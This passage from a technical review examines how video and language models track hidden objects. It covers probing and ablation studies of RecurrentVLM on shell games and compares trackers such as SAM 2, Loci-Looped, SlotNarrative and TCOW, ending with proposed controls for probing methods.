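| Allowing β up to 2 in the GDN layers | 94% | 98.8% | 30% | 49% | 1.0× |
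| Passing memory tokens between frame groups | 36% | 69.6% | 35% | 34% | 6.8× |
| Recurrent attention (RecurrentVLM) | 100% | 99.6% | 91% | 99% | 2.5× |

Running the model twice doubles its depth but didn't help with long games, so adding layers does not replace reusing results within a layer. RecurrentVLM's training included cup games of up to eight swaps and still-image games of up to 30, so its scores in the two long-game columns are for lengths not in its training data.

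The model scored 84% on 100 still images. If every update were equally likely to put the ball in a wrong slot, that score would mean about one update in 550 failed, and the model should have scored about 92% on 50 swaps. It scored 99% on that test, so its updates probably become less reliable late in a long game, although a test of 100 games can't establish this firmly.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues used games with three or five cups and up to three balls, and the training targets gave every ball's slot after each swap. On games with 50 swaps, RecurrentVLM scored 87% to 100%, while the fine-tuned ordinary model scored 20% to 44%. The five-cup games matter because Liu and Lee's proof applies to five or more objects, where the three-cup shortcut described earlier isn't available.

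Even in text, the strongest language models still struggle to track state over long sequences. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well when variables only received new values, but dropped to chance accuracy on swaps and repeated increments once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

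### Where the ball's position becomes readable

Ye and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of every layer in both models to find the ball's position, using the first 30 swaps of 100-swap still-image games.

The ordinary model showed the pattern described in the first section. The ball's slot became readable one attention layer deeper for about every two swaps (correlation 0.96) until the layers ran out. In RecurrentVLM, a probe could read the slot after attention layer 4 at all 100 swaps. The probe's accuracy averaged 94–96%, and 87% over the last ten swaps. RecurrentVLM's answers at the group markers were right 95.6% of the time and the ordinary model's 41.7%, which is consistent with the probe results.

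The ten-swap limit is specific to this trained model, since the same architecture did better in another run. In the experiment with several cups and balls, which used twice as much still-image training data, the ordinary model scored at least 90% on 30 swaps. It can't have used one attention layer for every two swaps, because that would take 15 layers and it has only eight. It could have merged neighbouring swaps in pairs, which would take five rounds, but Ye and colleagues don't report probes for that version.

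They also probed three points inside attention layer 4, using 50-swap games. The table shows how often a probe could read each quantity.

| Model and point in attention layer 4 | Current swap | Ball's last slot | Ball's new slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, after the whole layer | 100% | 36% | 36% |
| RecurrentVLM, at the input | 100% | 37% | 38% |
| RecurrentVLM, after attention | 100% | 100% | 95% |
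| RecurrentVLM, after the MLP | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately after attention. The current swap can already be read from the layer's input, attention fetches the ball's last slot from an earlier frame group, and the layer's output contains the new slot. Ye and colleagues say the MLP computes the new slot. In the finished model, though, a probe could read the new slot 95% of the time before the MLP ran, so attention also seems to do much of the combining of the swap with the last slot.

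### The parts that the answer depends on

Ye and colleagues also switched off attention heads one at a time. Layer 4 has 16 heads, and switching off any one of six of them cut accuracy on 50-swap games to between 28% and 57%, with the model losing the ball within the first few swaps. Switching off any single head in layer 3 or 5 left accuracy at 60% or more. The share of correct answers at swaps 31 to 50 fell to 37.7% when only layer 4 went back to ordinary keys and values, but was 98.8% when only layers 1 to 4 used recurrence.

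However, the model needs recurrence in all eight attention layers during training. Ye and colleagues also trained versions with recurrence in only four layers. The versions with recurrence in layers 1 to 4 or 3 to 6 learned the cup games but not the still-image games, and the version with recurrence in layers 5 to 8 learned neither fully.

Midway through one game (A), they then replaced the recomputed keys and values with those from another (B), and 98% of the later answers switched to match game B. Replacing only the keys and values of the latest frame group switched 83%. Copying the state of all 24 GDN layers switched none.

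In another test, they deleted the stored keys and values for all but the latest frame groups. With eight groups left, the model still scored 98% on VET-Bench and 91% on 50 still images. With four left, it scored 38% on VET-Bench. In the cup videos, eight groups cover the last two seconds, long after the ball has disappeared, so the model can't be going back to the opening frames to answer the question.

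Four groups cover one second of video, and a swap in VET-Bench lasts two seconds. If the model followed the cup by matching each frame group with the one before, one second should have been enough. The result suggests that the model needs to see most of a swap at once, although deleting stored tokens can also disrupt a network for unrelated reasons. With four groups left, the model also fell to 55% on 50 still images, even though four groups there contain four complete swaps.

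Reading outputs instead of inputs lowered overall accuracy slightly. After Ye and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the Perception Test's general questions, RecurrentVLM scored 76.7% and the ordinary model 78.5%. RecurrentVLM was 7.7 points worse on the order of events (about 23 questions) and 5.8 points better on "adversarial action" questions (about six questions), which they group with questions about the state after an action. They conclude that the recurrent model keeps the latest state and overwrites details of earlier moments. That would suit a model that stores an object's current position but would harm one that has to re-read the video.

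### How the update rule appeared during training

RecurrentVLM's loss on still-image games barely changed for about 1,200 steps, then fell almost to zero within the next 300. Its accuracy on 50-swap games rose from 35% at step 1,000 to 86% at step 1,500.

Ye and colleagues measured how often the model's answer at a marker matched its previous answer with the current swap applied, whether or not that previous answer was right. This share rose from 28% at step 1,000 to 92% at step 1,240. At step 1,240, only 50% of the answers at swaps 31 to 50 were correct, so the model was often applying the swap correctly to a wrong position. A model that worked out the position afresh from the whole video would not be expected to carry its earlier mistakes forward. This is the strongest evidence that RecurrentVLM updates information it has stored.

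The remaining improvement came from making each update more reliable. Ye and colleagues copied the MLPs in attention layer 4 and the three GDN layers below it from the finished model into the step 1,240 checkpoint. This raised the checkpoint's accuracy at swaps 31 to 50 from 50% to 82%. Copying the finished model's attention instead raised it only to 60%.

### Is the state a stored position?

The simplest explanation of these results is that the model stores the object's position as a slot, then retrieves that slot at the next swap and replaces it with a new one. But the experiments don't rule out an index.

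The model was trained to output the ball's slot at the end of every frame group, so it isn't surprising that a probe could read the slot there. The findings about which layer computes the slot and whether each update uses the previous result are more informative, because the loss didn't specify either. But they don't show what a model would store if it had learned only from final answers or from ordinary video.

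The copied state also contains much more than a position. The 98% result came from copying every token's keys and values for every earlier frame group in all eight attention layers. That is nearly all of game B, so the answer would switch whether the model stored a slot, kept an index on a cup or re-read the path. The 83% result is more useful. The other frame groups still came from game A, so the latest group must contain most of what the model uses. But that group could contain a cup's label and the cups' current order as well as the ball's slot. The donor and recipient games described earlier would separate these, and the head ablations suggest starting with layer 4.

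A better-controlled copying experiment would also use two games with the same latest swap. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) ran an equivalent test on a text model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of words. It paired prompts that had the same last input but different intermediate results before it, then copied activations between them. Copying at the start of the hidden reasoning switched the answer to the other prompt's in 90.1% of cases, but by the fifth hidden step, copying did so in only 0.5%. The last input could not have caused the switches because it was the same in both prompts.

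No probe tested for a cup index. In a game with one ball, the ball's cup is always the one that began in the ball's starting slot, so a label for that cup would stay the same while its slot changed. A researcher could train a probe to read the starting slot at the marker after the 50th swap. By then, knowing the starting slot barely helps predict the current one, so a model that stored only the current slot would not need to keep it. If a probe could read the starting slot, and erasing it changed the answers, the model would be using something like an index. An index could also produce the inherited mistakes, because a label that moved to the wrong cup would stay with that cup from then on.

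The layer-by-layer probes used the still-image games, which never show the ball, so the model can't solve them by following the ball's features. But it also doesn't have to detect that an object has disappeared or link the object to the cup that covered it. The cup videos require both. They also show continuous motion, which might let the model track the ball in a different way, and the versions with recurrence in only some layers learned the videos more easily than the still images. We therefore have good evidence that the model updates a state in the still-image games, but less evidence about how it follows a cup on video.

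### Text models that follow swaps or moved items

Text models trained on swaps don't necessarily update a position one step at a time. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* trained models on about 900,000 sequences of 100 rearrangements, with the correct arrangement as a target after every step, much as Ye and colleagues did. Yet the number of steps that a probe could read roughly doubled with each layer, the pattern that merging produces. Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, and they tended to do worse on longer sequences. Patching gave matching results, and neither method found evidence of step-by-step updating, so a target at every step doesn't force a model to store a state and update it. The ordinary Qwen3.5-4B, by contrast, added about two swaps per attention layer. It had far less training and fewer attention layers, which could explain the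 difference.

When the text names the objects, a language model may not keep a running state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* tested CodeLlama-13B on the stories about boxes mentioned in the first section. At the last word, probes for whether an object was in the queried box were nearly 90% accurate (chance was 50%), but probes for which box each mentioned object was in were below 30% (chance was about 12%). The model collected the information about one box when it read the question. It also seemed to mark objects as removed without regard to which box they were removed from. When a story put a hat in Box 3 and then included an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0, the model usually omitted the hat from Box 3's contents. This method works for most such stories because the model can search for the named objects. In the shell game, a swap names only two slots,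 and whether it moves the ball depends on where the ball is at that moment.

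## Trackers designed to follow hidden objects

Ye and colleagues had to search their model for the ball's position because training had determined where the model stored it. In a tracker with an explicit memory, engineers decide what the system stores about an object and how it finds the object again, but training still determines what many of the stored numbers mean.

### SAM 2: stored views of an object

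SAM 2, a model from Meta, outlines an object throughout a video after a user marks it in one frame. In *SAM 2* (2024), Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues explain that after each frame, the model shrinks its predicted outline, adds it to the frame's image features, and stores the result as a grid of vectors. The grid records what the frame looked like and which part of it was the object. The model also stores an object pointer, a vector of 256 numbers that summarises the object. According to *3AM* (2026), a tracker built on SAM 2.1, the memory holds the grid for the marked frame, grids for up to six recent frames, and up to 16 pointers.

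The patches of each new frame attend to this memory. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) describes this step as label transfer, in which a patch that matches a remembered patch of the object gets the label "object". SAM 2 therefore follows a visible object by matching features, as in the feature-trajectory account, except that it compares each frame with several earlier ones.

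When the object disappears, SAM 2 has nothing to outline. A separate output estimates whether the object is visible, and if it isn't, the model adds a learned "occluded" vector to that frame's grid. No part of the design computes where the hidden object is. Once the object has been out of sight for more than six stored frames, none of the recent grids shows it. The pointers reach back a little further, and the marked frame still shows the object, but only at the position where the user marked it. So after a long absence, SAM 2 depends mainly on re-identification.

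Its known failures fit this description. Ravi and colleagues report that it can lose objects after long occlusions and confuse neighbours that look alike, such as identical juggling balls. They suggest adding an explicit model of motion. They also tried passing the memories through a recurrent unit, which could have kept a running state, but this helped only slightly, and only on long videos. Adding pointers raised the score on a benchmark of long videos from 67.0 to 71.6 and left the average over nine other datasets almost unchanged.

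Object pointers carry some content, unlike Pylyshyn's indexes, which their name recalls. The pointers, unlike the grids, have no spatial position code attached, but Bromley, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Data Transformation Effects on Segment Anything 2*, trained a small network to predict an object's bounding box from its pointer alone. The boxes were rough but followed the object's place and size. Memorising may explain part of this success, because the network was trained on all of DAVIS, a set of short videos, and the examples also come from DAVIS. The pointer also changed when they pasted another object into the video, even in frames where the target was fully visible.

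### What SAM 2 uses when an object returns

Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, replaced parts of SAM 2's memory as the model read them and left everything else unchanged. They used 100 events in which an object disappeared for at least five frames and came back, and changed the memory only at the first frame after the object returned. For comparison, they ran the same test on ten DAVIS videos in which the object was generally in view. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how well the predicted outline matches the true one.

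| What the model reads | Object in view | Object has just returned |
|---|---|---|
| Its own memory | 0.926 | 0.459 |
| Grids from another object | 0.182 | 0.000 |
| Pointers from another object | 0.927 | 0.385 |
| A blend of other objects' grids | 0.126 | 0.003 |
| Zeros | 0.173 | 0.036 |

SAM 2 needs the right grids to find a returning object, and the pointers matter less. With its own memory intact, it found the object again in only 49 of the 100 events. In those 49, the wrong pointers lowered the score from 0.910 to 0.757.

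This experiment can't show whether SAM 2 finds a returning object by its appearance or by its last position, because the substitute grids came from other videos, which changed the appearance, position and background together. Substituting grids from an identical object elsewhere in the same video would be more informative. If the outline then landed on that other object, the model would be relying on position.

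Later trackers add information that SAM 2's design lacks. *HiM2SAM* (2025) attributes some failures during occlusion to neglected motion cues and adds a motion estimate and a longer memory. *SAMITE* (2025) gives the decoder an explicit cue about the target's position and prefers memories in which the target was nearby. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson et al., 2025) combines a tracker of this type with a detector that finds everything matching a phrase such as "yellow school bus". The detector doesn't distinguish individuals, as *EfficientSAM3* (2025) explains, so only the tracker could keep three identical cups apart.

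SAM 2 handles each object separately, whereas Meta's SAM 3.1 tracks many objects together through a shared memory. This could help keep two outlines from ending up on the same cup in a shell game. Meta reports better accuracy in crowded scenes, but a crowd of different-looking objects is easier to track than identical cups.

### Loci-Looped: a position that keeps moving

Loci-Looped comes closest to a pure example of an updated stored position. Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, gave each object its own slot with two codes. One, which they call the Gestalt code, describes shape and surface. The other holds the object's coordinates, its size and a priority value. At every frame, an encoder estimates both codes from the picture, and a second network predicts them from the previous frame's codes. The model then blends the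 two estimates. For position the rule is

P = α · P_observed + (1 − α) · P_predicted

and the Gestalt code has the same rule with its own α. If the picture suggests a horizontal coordinate of 40, the prediction is 50 and α is 0.2, the model stores 48. A small network sets α from the two estimates, the last position and how much of the object is covered. It can set α to exactly zero, and then the position continues on prediction alone.

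The model learned to predict the next frame of 1,000 synthetic videos in which objects moved in straight lines at constant speed. Training added a small penalty whenever α was above zero. The model's only other input was a picture of the empty background, so it was never given the positions of hidden objects.

Traub and colleagues tested the model on 35 videos in which objects passed behind a screen and stayed hidden for about ten frames on average. Of the slots that had picked up an object before it was hidden, 96.6% were still within 10% of the true position when the object left the scene. This share fell to 7.4% without the direct route from prediction to stored code. It was 43.6% when α followed how much of the object was visible, so the learned blend also matters. The average weight on the model's predictions was 99.2% during occlusion and 91.1% while objects were in view.

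In another test, one object never came out from behind the screen. The prediction error rose, and the model tended to "park" the object behind the screen until the screen fell over. So the stored position doesn't keep moving in a straight line regardless of the evidence. Applied to this model, Xie and Alanwar's three-world comparison might give "moving" at first and "static" once the object was overdue.

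The slot also holds appearance, so it resembles the object file that Kahneman and colleagues proposed. The experiments hid objects with screens and blackouts, but not in containers that carried them away, where a prediction from the object's own past motion would fail. The more recent *iSEE* follows hidden objects in a similar way.

### SlotNarrative: several cues on return

*Persistent Object Narratives for Token-Efficient Video Language Models* (Chen, Meng and Guo, August 2026) presents SlotNarrative, which prepares video for a language model by grouping all observations of each object. Each object's memory entry holds running averages of its appearance and motion features, a summary of five recent observations, its last position and velocity, and an identity number. The entry does not change while the object is out of sight.

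When something becomes visible, the system compares it with the entries of missing objects:

score = 0.3 · slot features + 0.2 · appearance + 0.2 · trajectory + 0.1 · recent observations + 0.2 · position

Each term measures similarity and is at most 1. The position term is highest when the object returns where its last velocity would have taken it. The best match takes over the old identity number if its score reaches 0.3; otherwise the system creates a new entry. At a scene cut, earlier motion doesn't help predict where objects will appear, so re-identification uses only the slot features and appearance, weighted equally.

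The design combines an index, a stored position and re-identification, but gives more weight to appearance. An identical object that came back in the wrong place would score 0.5 from the first two terms alone. It would get the old identity number unless the motion cues were clearly against the match or a better candidate competed for that number. At a scene cut, the system could not tell identical objects apart.

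Chen and colleagues tested the memory on general questions about videos, and it raised accuracy on a benchmark of long activities from 47.5% to 50.3%. They didn't compare the identity numbers with true tracks. They found that 49% of the slots were fragmented, with attention scattered over separate regions. For each object, the language model receives one identity token, plus a state token for each of eight stretches of the video. If an object is absent for a whole stretch, its state token is blanked out, so the model gets no estimate of where the object was.

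### TCOW: the hidden object or its container

Van Hoorick, Tokmakov and colleagues (2023), in *Tracking through Containers and Occluders in the Wild*, trained a video transformer, TCOW, to outline three things in every frame: the target, including any hidden parts, whatever hides it, and the container around it. It learned from 3,600 simulated scenes in which the simulator supplied the true outlines of hidden objects. TCOW has no separate memory. Its attention layers read the tokens of the current and earlier frames, so the information it uses when an object reappears depends on what it learned to encode in those tokens.

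The next table gives the percentage overlap between predicted and true outlines. In the pushed-container scenes, an object falls into a container, and a sliding box then knocks the container away.

| Prediction | Random scenes | Pushed containers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully hidden target, by TCOW | 16.6 | 16.0 |
| Fully hidden target, frozen at its last place | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Fully hidden target, moved at constant velocity | 15.6 | 10.8 |
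| Object in front of the target, by TCOW | 70.5 | 76.8 |
| Container, by TCOW | 71.6 | 78.2 |

TCOW located containers much better than their contents. On random scenes, it barely beat a constant-velocity baseline at locating the hidden target, though the baseline had the unfair advantage of starting from the simulator's perfect outlines. TCOW was clearly ahead on pushed containers, where the target's earlier velocity is a poor predictor of its position. A version trained only on visible pixels scored 0.1 on hidden targets but 60.0 on containers in the random scenes. A model can therefore identify the right container without being able to locate the object inside it.

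TCOW did much worse on real video, where its container score was 11.7 in office scenes and 7.6 in filmed cup games. Van Hoorick and colleagues found that shuffled identical cups were especially hard for it. GPT-6.1 can answer most questions about such games, but it only has to give a position such as "left", while TCOW has to outline the cup.

### Finding concepts inside TCOW

In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) studied what TCOW computes without deciding in advance what to look for. They ran the model on 30 videos and collected the keys from every attention head. Within each video, they grouped similar neighbouring keys into regions that extend over space and time, then averaged the keys in each region into one vector. They then clustered these vectors across videos to get "concepts", which can be inspected by seeing where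 each one appears in the videos.

To rank the concepts, they masked them and measured the damage. Masking one at a time did little because transformers can compensate for small losses. They therefore masked many randomly chosen concepts at once, across all layers, and repeated this thousands of times. A concept's importance is

sᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ [D(ỹ, y) − D(ŷₖ, y)], summed over the trials that masked concept i

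where K is the number of trials, D is the score against the true answer y, ỹ is the normal output and ŷₖ is the output in trial k. For TCOW, the score was the overlap of its outlines. Removing concepts from most to least important lowered the score faster than removing them in random order, so the ranking captures something real.

TCOW's most important concept, in layer 5, covered both the target and similar-looking objects in similar places. The second most important, in layer 9, followed the target throughout the video. The third, in layer 3, marked a fixed region of the picture. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the model first picks out possible lookalikes and then uses them to track the target more precisely. In another example, some middle-layer concepts marked containers and collisions, and concepts in later layers tracked objects through occlusion.

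The clearest concept that follows a container and not its contents came from another model, a VideoMAE trained to classify actions. For clips of someone dropping an object into a container, the model's second most important concept formed a ring around the container and left out the object. Kowal and colleagues also found container concepts in a VideoMAE trained only to reconstruct missing pixels. Xie and Alanwar later showed that VideoMAE's reconstructed video keeps almost nothing of a hidden ball, so a container concept is poor evidence that a model retains information about what is inside.

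Masking a container's tokens also removes any other information they encode. Xie and Alanwar could tell from a closed box's tokens whether a ball was inside, so in a model like theirs a "container concept" might matter because its tokens encode what is inside. Grouping by region can also miss information encoded outside an object's outline, as the direction of motion partly is in V-JEPA 2.

### Positive controls for a probe

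A positive control is a case in which a test ought to succeed, and Xie and Alanwar's belief probe still lacks one with a built-in memory. Each system here should give a different result:

| System | Accounts it combines | What a sound test should find while the object is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 2 | Feature matching and re-identification | Old views of the object, but no position that keeps up with it |
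| Loci-Looped | Updated position with appearance attached | The current position, unless the inner route is removed |
| SlotNarrative | Index, last position and re-identification | The identity number, and a position that stays fixed |
| TCOW | Learned, with a strong link to the container | The container, and the target's own place only weakly |

Loci-Looped is the best candidate for the belief probe because its position code is known and the version without the inner route can serve as a matched negative control. Researchers would first have to train it on the probe's scenes.

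Each memory entry in SlotNarrative stores a velocity as plain numbers, but when Chen and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict velocity from the system's separate trajectory vector, the probe explained less than 1% of the variation. Someone who probed only that vector could wrongly conclude that the system keeps no record of motion.

A control also has to test whether a model's performance depends on the content of its memory. Tiwari and colleagues attached a memory to a version of V-JEPA 2 and had it predict the features of a place it had seen before. The memory cut the error from 0.131 to 0.044, but a memory from an unrelated scene cut it to 0.046, so almost all of the benefit came from something other than remembering the right place. SAM 2 would pass this check, because it lost the object when given the wrong grids.

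A method that works on these controls may still fail on a general video model, because Loci-Looped keeps position in a few dedicated numbers and a general model may not. RecurrentVLM would be a harder and more realistic control, since it has no separate store for the ball's position.
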